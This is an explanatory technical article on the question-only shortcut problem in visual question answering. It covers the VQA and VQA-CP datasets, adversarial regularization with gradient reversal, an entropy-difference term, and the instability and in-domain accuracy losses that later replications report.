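# Debiasing Multimodal Models with a Question-Only Model: Adversarial Training, RUBi and Their Failure Modes

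## Visual question answering, language shortcuts and the VQA-CP test

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" or "What color are her eyes?" A model can often score well from the question alone, because people ask predictable questions and the answers follow patterns. Since 2018, researchers have tried to reduce this reliance on the question by training the main model, which receives both the image and the question, alongside a second model that receives only the question. They use the second model's guesses to change what the main model learns, and only the main model is used after training.

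### The task and the classic model

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task its standard form and collected a dataset later called VQA v1. For each of 204,721 photographs, crowd workers wrote three questions meant to stump a "smart robot", and ten other workers answered each question. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, two thirds if two did, and one third if only one did. A model's accuracy is its average credit across questions. Papers usually break accuracy down by answer type into Yes/No (38% of the questions in VQA v1), Number (12%) and Other, which covers everything else, including colors, objects, sports and rooms.

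Nearly nine answers in ten are a single word, so most early systems treated VQA as classification. Their builders took the most frequent answers in the training data (the top 1,000 cover 83% of all answers in VQA v1) and trained a network to pick one. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, write such a network as four functions, one inside another:

$$f(v,q) = c\big(m(e_v(v),\, e_q(q))\big)$$

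The image encoder $e_v$ turns the image $v$ into one or more vectors, and the question encoder $e_q$ does the same for the question $q$. The fusion step $m$ combines them. The classifier $c$ then gives every candidate answer a raw score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss over $n$ examples,

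$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid v_i, q_i),$$

where $p(a_i \mid v_i, q_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer $a_i$. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the network got that probability from the image or from the question.

The debiasing experiments of 2018 to 2021 repeatedly used two networks of this design, SAN and UpDn. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced SAN, which uses the question vector to weight 196 square regions of the image twice before picking an answer. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced UpDn, which weights regions proposed by an object detector instead of the cells of a fixed grid.

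Newer systems have superseded both. An ensemble of 30 UpDn models won the 2017 VQA Challenge with 70.34%. The best score on the same test that de Faria, Bastos and colleagues found for *Visual Question Answering* (2023) was 84.03%, from a large pretrained transformer. The survey by Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, *Visual Question Answering* (2025), still includes the same four parts, though transformers now do most of the encoding. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how many current models have no fixed answer list and instead use a language model to generate the answer from the question and a set of visual tokens.

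### What the question gives away

In VQA v1, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87%. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report these figures in *Making the V in VQA Matter* and repeat an explanation for some of the skew: the workers could see the image as they wrote their questions, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless the image contained one. Other regularities come from the world, where most ripe bananas are yellow.

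To measure how well answers can be predicted from the question alone, researchers train a question-only model, which gets no image. The best one that Agrawal and colleagues tried in 2015 scored 50.39% on VQA v1. Adding the image raised the score to only 57.75%, with gains of about two points each on Yes/No and Number questions and thirteen on Other. People scored 40.81% without the image and 83.30% with it. The question-only model probably did better than people who couldn't see the image because it had trained on a large sample of the answers and could learn their frequencies, while people had only common sense to go on.

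Cross-entropy does little to discourage a network from ignoring the image. Suppose the training set has 100 questions about the color of a banana, 90 with the answer "yellow" and 10 with "green". A network that ignores the image and always outputs 0.9 for yellow and 0.1 for green gets 90 right, with an average loss of 0.33. If the colors were evenly split, the lowest average loss it could reach without the image would be 0.69. The skew therefore removes more than half of the loss that would otherwise push the network to learn what a green banana looks like. Linking the words "color" and "banana" to "yellow" is also far easier than finding a banana in a photograph and judging its color. A network's language prior is its learned prediction of the answer from the question alone. A shortcut is a pattern, like the one about bananas, that predicts answers in the training data but fails when the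 data change.

Dataset builders usually split examples at random into a training set and a test set, so the two share the same answer frequencies. In VQA v1, for example, "tennis" is the most common answer to sports questions in both the training and the validation data. A network that has memorized these frequencies benefits from them as much on the test set as in training. Its in-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out data distributed like the training data, therefore does not show whether it recognized a racket in the image or only a familiar question.

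Models can also answer many questions in current benchmarks without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the text of 18 image benchmarks without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. The team removed 40.7% of 23,250 items as answerable from text. But the causes are only partly the same. In some items the wording or the options reveal the answer, and others ask for facts that a language model already has, so a high score without the image does not necessarily mean that a model learned the answer frequencies of a particular training set.

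### VQA v2 and VQA-CP

Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the prior in the data. For each question in VQA v1, they showed a worker the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, pairs most questions with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, for example because photographs of bananas that aren't yellow are scarce. In about 9% of cases, the new majority answer matched the old one.

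The question-only score fell only slightly, from 48.21% on VQA v1 to 43.01% on the VQA v2 validation set. On the official VQA v2 test it was 44.26%, which later papers quote as "about 44%". Although each question in VQA v2 has two different answers, some answers are still more common than others across questions, and "baseball" and "tennis" are still the most common sports. Training on the balanced data made models somewhat more sensitive to the image. One attention-based model gave identical answers to both images in 59.9% of pairs after training on VQA v1, and in 49.4% after training on the balanced set. But answer frequencies are still similar in the training and test portions of VQA v2, so a model can still improve its test score by learning them.

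In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) kept the existing images and questions but changed how they were split between training and test. They made two versions of the resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), one from VQA v1 and one from VQA v2. They first pooled the training and validation examples, since the official test answers are not public. They then grouped examples that had both the same opening words in the question and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same group if both answers are "white", but into different groups if the dog is black.

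Each group of questions goes entirely to training or entirely to test. The procedure places a group in the test set, then adds to the training set the unassigned group that covers most of the words that the test set contains and the training set still lacks. It repeats this until the test set holds about a third of the data, and the remaining groups go to training. VQA-CP v2 ends up with about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, and 99% of the content words in its test questions also occur in training questions. A model may therefore have learned the word "black" from other training questions but never seen it as the answer to a question that begins "What color is the". The most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

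VQA-CP tests out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data where the link between questions and answers differs from training. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the test is flawed because its answer frequencies are roughly the training frequencies inverted. Always giving the most common training answer for a question's opening words scores 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The VQA-CP v2 score would be zero if the people who supplied the answers always agreed.

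Accuracy also drops sharply for models that receive the image. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) reports that UpDn dropped from 63.48% on VQA v2 to 39.74% on VQA-CP v2, and SAN from 52.41% to 24.96%. Agrawal and colleagues had measured 52.02% for SAN on VQA v2 in 2017. The table compares these results with those of the 2017 question-only model. Each row describes a separately trained copy of the model, because the two datasets have different training sets. The VQA v2 figures are from the validation set.

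| Model | Dataset | Overall | Yes/No | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | VQA v2 | 43.01 | 67.95 | 30.97 | 27.20 |
| Question-only | VQA-CP v2 | 15.95 | 35.09 | 11.63 | 7.11 |
| SAN | VQA v2 | 52.41 | 70.06 | 39.28 | 47.84 |
| SAN | VQA-CP v2 | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
| UpDn | VQA v2 | 63.48 | 81.18 | 42.14 | 55.66 |
| UpDn | VQA-CP v2 | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |

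SAN loses 27 points overall, about as many as a model with no image. Ramakrishnan and colleagues take UpDn's smaller loss of 24 points as a sign that it relies less on the prior. The breakdown by question type supports this only for the Other questions, where UpDn loses 10 points and SAN 26. On Yes/No questions UpDn loses more than SAN, and both end up below the 50% expected from random guessing. The split explains much of this. When it puts the "yes" group for some opening words in the test set and the "no" group in training, every training question with that opening has the answer "no". A model that learns to answer "no" whenever it sees that opening will be right on all of those questions in training and wrong on all of them in the test.

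### Two kinds of information in a question

A question-only model uses the wording of a question to infer both the type of answer and the most likely answer. The words "What color is the" show that the answer should be a color, which any model needs to know. They also make white a statistically likely answer, which can mislead the model when the plate in the picture is blue. Agrawal and colleagues drew a related distinction in the VQA-CP paper between what a model should recognize in the image and which answers are plausible. They argued that models that don't separate the two learn from the training pairs that plates are white, and then rely on that more than on the image.

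A question-only model can learn what kind of answer a question calls for and which answer of that kind is most common. In an invented example with 1,000 candidate answers, a model that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy loss of 6.91. Learning that the answer must be one of ten equally likely colors cuts the loss to 2.30. Learning that "white" is right 70% of the time, with the other nine colors sharing the rest equally, cuts it to 1.27. Most of the improvement in this example comes from knowing the kind of answer, which is harmless, so a low question-only loss is not by itself evidence of a harmful shortcut. Knowing the most common answer can also help when the image is unclear, as "blue" is a sensible guess for the color of the sky.

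Researchers have used question-only models to reduce reliance on the language shortcut in two main ways. The first removes information from the question encoding. Ramakrishnan and colleagues connect a question-only model to the main model's question encoder and train the encoder to make the question-only model fail. They warn that too much adversarial pressure removes even the information that "What color" calls for a color. The second changes the loss. Cadene and colleagues use the question-only model to modify the main model's scores during training, so that examples with an easily guessed answer count for less and examples where the obvious guess is wrong count for more.

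## Training a question-only adversary through reversed gradients

In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method, adversarial regularization, the question-only model is an adversary trained to predict the answer from the question encoding, while the encoder is trained to make it fail. If nothing in the question encoding points to a particular answer, the rest of the main model has to get the answer from the image.

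### Two losses that pull in opposite directions

For each example $i$, the question encoder $g$ produces a vector $q_i$ and the image encoder $h$ produces a vector $v_i$. The fusion step and classifier, together written $f$, turn these vectors into the main model's answer probabilities, $f(v_i, q_i)$. The adversary $f_Q$ is a two-layer network with 256 hidden units that receives only $q_i$ and outputs its own probability for every candidate answer.

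The main model's loss, $L_{VQA}$, is the usual cross-entropy. The adversary has the same kind of loss on its own predictions:

$$L_{QA} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log f_Q(q_i)[a_i],$$

where $[a_i]$ picks out the probability of the right answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the two in one objective:

$$\min_{f,g,h}\;\max_{f_Q}\; L_{VQA} - \lambda_Q L_{QA}.$$

The adversary's loss has a minus sign in the objective, so maximizing over $f_Q$ makes the adversary as accurate as possible. Minimizing over $g$ raises the adversary's loss as far as possible without giving up too much of the main model's accuracy. The coefficient $\lambda_Q$ sets how much increase in the main model's loss is acceptable for a given rise in the adversary's loss. When $\lambda_Q = 0$, the main model trains as usual.

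Only the question encoder is trained on both losses. The image encoder, fusion step and classifier learn from $L_{VQA}$ alone, and the adversary learns from $L_{QA}$ alone. The encoder receives the gradient of the adversary's loss with its sign flipped, whereas in ordinary joint training that gradient would teach it to make the answer easier to predict.

Suppose slightly raising one number in a question vector would lower the main loss at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.8. The encoder's combined gradient for that number is $-0.5 + 0.8\lambda_Q$. With $\lambda_Q = 0.15$, the gradient is $-0.38$, so training still raises the number, but more slowly. With $\lambda_Q = 1$, it is $+0.3$, so training lowers the number even though this raises the main loss.

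### Gradient reversal in domain adaptation

The sign flip comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014). Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier that worked on two image domains when only one had labels, such as labeled computer-generated digits and unlabeled photographs of house numbers. They added a second classifier that learned to predict the domain from the network's internal features, and trained the network to produce features that made those predictions fail.

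To do this with standard software, they put a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. On the forward pass, the layer outputs its input unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. No real function behaves both ways, so they call it a "pseudo-function", but training software needs only the two rules. Rewritten for VQA, with $\theta$ for a network's parameters and $\mu$ for the learning rate, their updates are

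$$\theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{VQA}}{\partial \theta_g} - \lambda_Q \frac{\partial L_{QA}}{\partial \theta_g}\right), \qquad \theta_{f_Q} \leftarrow \theta_{f_Q} - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_{QA}}{\partial \theta_{f_Q}}.$$

The technique worked well on several pairs of domains. When Ganin and Lempitsky trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits blended into color photographs, it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for training directly on labeled blended digits. The technique failed to adapt a model from handwritten digits to house numbers. Researchers still use the layer in multimodal networks. For example, *Robust Multi-modal Task-oriented Communications with Redundancy-aware Representations* (2025) applies it to reduce the overlap between what different modalities encode.

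Domain adaptation also has a theoretical argument for hiding the domain. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) start from a known upper bound on a classifier's error in the new domain. The bound is the sum of the error in the old domain, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and other terms. Features that don't reveal the domain make the measure of how easily the domains can be told apart small.

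That argument does not carry over to VQA. The main digit classifier does not have to predict whether a digit came from a computer or a camera, so its features can often lose this information with little effect on its accuracy. The VQA adversary, however, is trained to predict the same answers as the main model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues see their closest precedent in an image-editing network that removes attributes such as age from its encoding of a face, then receives the desired attributes as a separate input. Their VQA model receives no replacement for what the question encoder drops, so it has to recover that information by combining the question vector with the image.

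### What a perfect adversary would erase

A small example shows the harm this can do. Suppose a dataset has two equally common types of question, "Is the banana ripe?" and "What color is the banana?" The answers to the first are 90% "yes" and 10% "no", and the answers to the second are 80% "yellow" and 20% "green". Across the whole dataset, the answers are 45% "yes", 5% "no", 40% "yellow" and 10% "green".

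Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, and it equals the lowest average cross-entropy a model can reach using only those probabilities. The entropy of the overall answer frequencies is 1.60 bits (one bit is 0.69 in the natural-log units of the losses given earlier). Given the question type, the average entropy falls to 0.60 bits, so the question type provides exactly 1 bit of information about the answer. That bit only separates yes/no answers from colors, because the two question types have no answers in common.

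Now suppose people ask both questions about every image, and the image always determines both answers. The table compares an encoding that keeps the question type with one where a perfect adversary has removed it.

| | Keeps the question type | Erases the question type |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest question-only loss | 0.60 bits | 1.60 bits |
| Best question-only accuracy | 85% | 45% |
| Lowest main-model loss | 0 bits | 1 bit |
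| Best main-model accuracy | 100% | 50% |

After erasure, the main model has the visual information that the banana is green and unripe, but it can't determine whether to answer "green" or "no". It gets at most half the questions right.

The skew in the answers remains after adversarial training. *LEACE* (2023), which develops a method for removing a concept from a network's representations, proves that erasure is complete when no predictor can beat the best constant prediction. In this example, that prediction is the overall answer frequencies, 45/5/40/10. A classifier can store these frequencies without reading the question, and they still make "yes" nine times as likely as "no". The adversary has removed the useful bit and left the main model free to learn the preference for "yes" and "yellow".

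Erasure works better when the wording predicts which answer of a given kind is right. If two equally common question openings both call for yes or no, and the answer is "yes" 90% of the time for one and "no" 90% of the time for the other, the answers are evenly split overall and have an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the opening reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the opening carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. All of that information is a shortcut. A perfect adversary would remove exactly those 0.53 bits, and a model that can read the answer from the image would lose nothing.

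In principle, $\lambda_Q$ can separate these cases. Erasing the shortcut raises the adversary's loss without raising the main model's, so it lowers the combined objective for any positive $\lambda_Q$. Erasing the question type raises both losses by 1 bit, which lowers the combined objective only if $\lambda_Q$ exceeds 1. But this calculation assumes that both networks always reach their lowest possible loss. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 began to fall once $\lambda_Q$ passed about 0.2 and had dropped sharply by 0.35. They attribute the drop to the removal of nearly all the information in the question encoding that could distinguish one answer from another.

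A more direct remedy would be to remove only the information that predicts the answer within each kind of question. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts erasing information from foundation models across a whole dataset with erasing it within each stratum of the task. If the strata were yes/no questions and color questions, the information about question type would stay. The 2018 adversary does not separate questions this way, and its loss treats every correct prediction the same.

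### The difference-of-entropies term

Ramakrishnan and colleagues recognized part of this problem: expecting a blue sky is fine, provided that the model revises the expectation after seeing the image. They therefore added a second term, which compares the adversary's uncertainty with the main model's:

$$L_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(H\big(f_Q(q_i)\big) - H\big(f(v_i,q_i)\big)\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a set of answer probabilities. The full objective becomes

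$$\min_{f,g,h}\;\max_{f_Q}\; L_{VQA} - \lambda_Q L_{QA} - \lambda_H L_H.$$

Suppose the adversary gives "blue" 70% and "gray" 30%, an entropy of 0.88 bits. The main model, which also uses the photograph, gives "blue" 95% and "gray" 5%, an entropy of 0.29 bits. Training pushes the encoder to increase the difference, here 0.59 bits. This term rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct, so it would be just as large if the main model gave "gray" 95% when the photograph showed a blue sky. Only $L_{VQA}$ rewards correct answers.

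Although $L_H$ depends on all the networks, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use it to update only the question encoder. If $L_H$ also updated the adversary, the adversary would be trained to minimize it and could do so by giving confident answers to arbitrary question vectors. The rest of the main model could make $L_H$ large by giving overconfident answers regardless of the image, and the team observed that this could lead to serious overfitting. The full set of updates is as follows.

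| Term | Question encoder | Image encoder, fusion step and classifier | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{VQA}$ | Updated to lower it | Updated to lower it | No update |
| $L_{QA}$ | Updated to raise it | No update | Updated to lower it |
| $L_H$ | Updated to raise it | No update | No update |

The formula only resembles conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term "mutual information" in their abstract for the conference proceedings, but they explain in the paper why it doesn't fit. In a true mutual information, the question-only probabilities would equal the main model's probabilities averaged over all the images that could accompany the question. Here they come from the adversary, a separate network whose output isn't constrained to match that average.

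The difference between the adversary's entropy and the main model's can be far from the true mutual information. A main model that ignores the image and always answers "yes" with 90% probability has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the encoder's features lead the adversary to give "yes" and "no" 50% each, its entropy is 1 bit and the difference is 0.53 bits, although the mutual information between the image and the main model's answer is zero. The difference can also be negative, which conditional mutual information never is, if the adversary is more confident than the main model.

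The extra term nevertheless made training less sensitive to $\lambda_Q$, so SAN kept more of its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 over a much wider range of values. When the researchers fixed $\lambda_Q$ and varied $\lambda_H$, accuracy jumped as soon as $\lambda_H$ rose above zero, then declined slowly as it increased further. They explain that the extra term both sharpens the main model's answers and weakens the question-only prior, whereas the adversarial loss only weakens the prior.

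The banana example suggests a further reason. If both networks gave accurate probabilities, erasing the question type would raise both entropies by 1 bit and leave their difference at 0.60. Erasing the yes/no shortcut would raise only the adversary's entropy, so the difference would grow from 0.47 to 1. The term would therefore add pressure to remove only the information that the image can replace.

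### Results on VQA-CP and the original datasets

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested each term separately and together. They used $\lambda_Q = 0.15$ and $\lambda_H = 25$ for SAN, and $\lambda_Q = 0.005$ and $\lambda_H = 0.05$ for UpDn. The two models' coefficients are on different scales because UpDn's version of cross-entropy scores each candidate answer separately. To choose the coefficients, the team first roughly balanced the size of the gradients reaching the question encoding, then searched nearby values. VQA-CP has no validation set, so the reported gains come from the settings that did best on the test set and are somewhat optimistic.

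In the table, the last column comes from separate copies that the team trained on VQA v2 with the same coefficients.

| Model | VQA-CP v2 overall | Yes/No | Number | Other | VQA v2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 | 52.41 |
| SAN + adversary | 27.24 | 54.50 | 14.91 | 16.33 | 52.18 |
| SAN + entropy term | 25.75 | 42.21 | 12.08 | 20.87 | 52.38 |
| SAN + both | 33.29 | 56.65 | 15.22 | 26.02 | 52.31 |
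| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn + adversary | 40.08 | 42.34 | 13.02 | 46.33 | 60.53 |
| UpDn + entropy term | 40.43 | 42.62 | 12.19 | 47.03 | 63.43 |
| UpDn + both | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 |

Using the adversary and the entropy term together raised SAN's accuracy by 8.33 points, far more than the sum of their separate gains. The adversary alone improved accuracy on Yes/No questions but reduced it on Other questions, as would be expected if it removed both shortcuts and information about the kind of answer. Adding the entropy term raised accuracy on Other questions above that of the original SAN. With both terms, SAN also beat GVQA, which scored 31.30%. Agrawal and colleagues had designed GVQA for the same purpose, with separate components for recognizing what is in the image and predicting the kind of answer.

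UpDn gained only 1.43 points overall. Its Yes/No accuracy rose by 23 points, from 42.27% to 65.49%, but its Other accuracy fell by almost 11, from 46.05% to 35.48%. The reported scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are Yes/No, 15% Number and 56% Other. Weighted by those shares, Yes/No questions added 6.8 points to the overall score, Number questions added 0.5, and Other questions subtracted 5.9. UpDn started below chance on Yes/No questions, so guessing those answers at random and leaving the rest unchanged would have raised its overall score by about 2.3 points, more than the full method did.

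UpDn gained more than SAN on Yes/No questions. Its overall gain was smaller because it lost so much on Other questions, where it had been more than twice as accurate as SAN and so had more to lose. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest instead that UpDn gained less overall because it relied less on the language prior from the start, but its larger gain on Yes/No questions is evidence against that explanation.

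The largest improvement came on VQA-CP v1, where the answers are more skewed. Adding both the adversary and the entropy term raised SAN's accuracy from 26.88% to 43.43%. About 16 of those 16.55 points came from Yes/No questions, where accuracy rose from 35.34% to 74.16%. Accuracy on Other questions rose only from 24.70% to 25.32%. Each term's separate contribution on this dataset is unclear, because the paper reports 28.02% for the adversary alone and 27.83% for the entropy term alone, but its scores by answer type imply about 25% and 27%. If the implied figures are right, the adversary alone lowered SAN's accuracy.

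The method lowers accuracy somewhat on data where the training frequencies still hold. On VQA v1, SAN fell from 55.86% to 52.15%, with most of the loss on Yes/No questions. On the VQA v2 validation set, SAN lost only 0.10 points and UpDn lost 0.73. UpDn had lost 2.95 points with the adversary alone, so the entropy term recovered most of the drop. The validation figure for SAN may understate its loss, since on the official VQA v2 test the version with both terms scored 52.95%, 2.33 points below plain SAN. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, also measured much larger in-domain losses when they applied the method to another version of UpDn. Cadene and colleagues later compared RUBi with the method's VQA-CP v2 results.

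When asked about the color of a dress, plain SAN answered "blue" even more often than that answer appeared in the training data, although few of the test answers were blue. With both terms, its answers followed the training frequencies less closely but still didn't fully match those of the test set. In some examples, the model's attention also shifted to a different part of the image.

### How much the encoding still reveals

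Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured question-only accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 training set as evidence that the encoder had lost information about the answer. A question-only model given plain SAN's encoding scored 24.84%, while the adversary given the encoding of SAN with both terms scored 13.85%. They conclude that the method had effectively restricted the information about the answer in the encoding.

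The second number is too low to show that. About 40% of the training questions are Yes/No, judging by the reported scores and the sizes of the datasets, so giving the more common of those two answers to every question would score around 20%. An adversary could learn to do this even with no information about the question. One that scores 13.85% has probably failed to keep up with an encoder that keeps changing, and its score doesn't measure how much a better-trained model could extract.

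Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran the check that is missing here. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, using dialect as a proxy. The adversary's accuracy ended at 49.0%, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data to predict race, and it reached 56.0%. Such a classifier had reached 64.5% without adversarial training, so the method removed only some of the information. Larger adversaries, more weight on the adversary and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed everything.

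*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem in models that predict age. A simple classifier trained afterwards still recovered a considerable amount of the information that adversarial training was meant to suppress. According to the paper, this is especially likely when the adversary is small or when the unwanted attribute is correlated with the prediction target. In VQA, the adversary and the main model predict the same target.

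The main model can still use the unwanted information when the adversary performs at chance. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give an example with two features, one for a person's profession and one for gender. The network has to combine them into a single number that predicts profession but not gender. One solution uses only the profession feature. Another mixes in some of the gender feature, but the gender classifier still scores 50% and the profession classifier 100%. Training favors the mixed solution because it separates the professions by a wider margin, so the final classifier uses gender. Under simplifying assumptions, Kumar and colleagues prove that adversarial training can leave the unwanted feature in place, remove features that the main task needs, or do both.

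## How the adversary damages training and the question representation

Grand and Belinkov repeated the experiment in 2019 with a newer network and looked more closely at the side effects. The adversary could still raise accuracy on VQA-CP, but it made training unstable and reduced in-domain accuracy far more than Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported.

### Test gains and in-domain losses

Grand and Belinkov's main model was Pythia, a version of UpDn that won the 2018 VQA Challenge. The adversary had two layers and 512 hidden units. Its exact size made little difference, although one-layer adversaries worked less well. They left out the difference-of-entropies term, so their results show the effect of the adversary alone.

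Their version multiplies the adversary's loss by a weight $\lambda_{ADV}$ and multiplies the gradient by a reversal strength $\lambda_{GRL}$ as it passes back through the reversal layer. The gradient that reaches the question encoder is therefore scaled by the product $\lambda_{ADV}\lambda_{GRL}$. The best settings were $\lambda_{ADV} = 0.01$ and $\lambda_{GRL} = 0.1$ on VQA-CP v1 (a product of 0.001), and $\lambda_{ADV} = 0.005$ and $\lambda_{GRL} = 1$ on VQA-CP v2 (a product of 0.005). In the sweep on v1, large values of one coefficient worked best with small values of the other, as one would expect if the product matters most. No run with $\lambda_{ADV} = 0.001$ beat plain Pythia in that sweep, and many runs with $\lambda_{ADV}$ above 1 never converged.

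VQA-CP has no validation set, so Grand and Belinkov held back a random 10% of the training questions. They used accuracy on these questions to decide when to stop training and to report in-domain performance. They could not use it to choose the coefficients, because selecting for in-domain accuracy favors a weak adversary. They chose the coefficients on the test set, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues had, but published results for all the values they tried.

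The "In-domain" column below gives accuracy on the held-out 10%. The last column comes from copies trained on the original VQA v1 or v2 with the same coefficients.

| Dataset | Training | Test overall | Yes/No | Number | Other | In-domain | Original VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1 | Pythia | 37.87 | 42.58 | 14.16 | 42.71 | 65.79 | 62.68 |
| VQA-CP v1 | + adversary | 45.69 | 77.64 | 13.21 | 26.97 | 46.94 | 46.34 |
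| VQA-CP v1 | + adversary, gradual start | 44.09 | 75.01 | 13.40 | 25.67 | 46.45 | 46.71 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Pythia | 38.80 | 41.70 | 12.17 | 44.59 | 67.76 | 63.27 |
| VQA-CP v2 | + adversary | 36.33 | 59.33 | 14.01 | 30.41 | 50.63 | 48.78 |
| VQA-CP v2 | + adversary, gradual start | 42.33 | 59.74 | 14.78 | 40.76 | 56.90 | 51.92 |

On VQA-CP v1, the adversary raised the test score by 7.82 points and lowered the in-domain score by 18.85. On v2, it lowered both scores when it was active from the first step. When it was introduced gradually, it raised the test score by 3.53 points and lowered the in-domain score by 10.86.

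A model that gives up the language prior loses some in-domain accuracy. The Yes/No scores on v1 fit this explanation, rising 35 points on the test set and falling 22 in-domain (from 86.98% to 65.32%). But the Other scores fell in both settings, by 16 points on the test set and 19 in-domain (from 56.41% to 37.22%). A preference for the common training answers helps in-domain and hurts on the test set, so losing that preference can't easily explain both drops. The model had probably also lost information that it needs regardless of the answer frequencies.

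The Yes/No gain is also a little suspicious, because Pythia with the adversary scored 12 points higher on the test set's Yes/No questions than on in-domain ones. A model that based its answers on the image should do about equally well on both, so some of the gain may come from favoring answers that were rare in training.

### Unstable gradients and the gradual start

The reversed gradient that reaches the question encoder keeps changing as the adversary learns. Grand and Belinkov recorded the size of the gradients during training and found that the adversary made the encoder's updates much noisier. In the worst runs, the gradients exploded, growing so large that training could not recover. The researchers held the learning rate constant to keep the two networks' gradients on a similar scale. This lowered plain Pythia's accuracy by 1.1% but made adversarial training considerably more stable.

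They also tried bringing in the adversary's influence gradually, much as Ganin and colleagues had done in domain adaptation. The reversal strength at training step $t$ was

$$\lambda_{GRL}(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le \mu \\ c\,(t-\mu)/w & \mu < t \le \mu + w \\ c & t > \mu + w \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the delay, $w$ is the length of the warm-up and $c$ is the final strength. The best schedule on v2 had a delay of 2,000 steps and a warm-up of 4,000. With $c = 1$, the encoder learns from the main loss alone until step 2,000, receives the reversed gradient at half strength at step 4,000, and receives it at full strength from step 6,000. Training ran for up to 16,000 steps.

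Without a schedule, no combination of coefficients beat plain Pythia on the v2 test set. The schedule raised the adversarial model's score by 6 points. Nearly all of the gain came from Other questions, where accuracy rose from 30.41% to 40.76%, while Yes/No accuracy rose by less than half a point. This suggests that an adversary active from the start prevents the encoder from learning to tell open-ended questions apart, and that an encoder that has already learned this can keep some of the ability.

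The same approach failed on v1. Plain Pythia overfits about twice as fast there, and its test accuracy starts to fall after roughly 2,000 steps as it learns the skewed answer frequencies. An adversary introduced after that has to undo a shortcut the model has already learned. Faster schedules didn't solve the problem. Every scheduled run scored below a run that used the same coefficients from the first step, and many diverged, especially those with short warm-ups. Only five scheduled runs beat plain Pythia, and three of those had no delay. Grand and Belinkov conclude that the stronger the bias in a dataset, the earlier the adversary has to start. However, an early start also gives the encoder less time to learn what it should keep.

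Adversarial training has caused similar problems in text models. When Elazar and Goldberg raised the adversary's weight to 5, their sentiment classifier never exceeded chance accuracy of 50%. With five adversaries it stayed at chance for five epochs, and with ten it could not learn the task. *BLIND* (2022), which presents a method for reducing bias without demographic labels, describes an early attempt at adversarial training as "highly unstable and impractical".

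### Which questions got worse

Grand and Belinkov broke down the VQA-CP v1 test results by the opening words of the question. The table gives some of the largest changes.

| Question opening | Main answer type | Questions | Pythia | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a | Yes/No | 6,501 | 16.75 | 93.41 |
| Is this a | Yes/No | 7,177 | 29.70 | 86.27 |
| Does the | Yes/No | 3,525 | 24.02 | 94.34 |
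| How many people are | Number | 2,118 | 11.96 | 21.08 |
| Is this | Yes/No | 13,063 | 76.96 | 64.85 |
| What color is the | Other | 4,418 | 47.71 | 21.36 |
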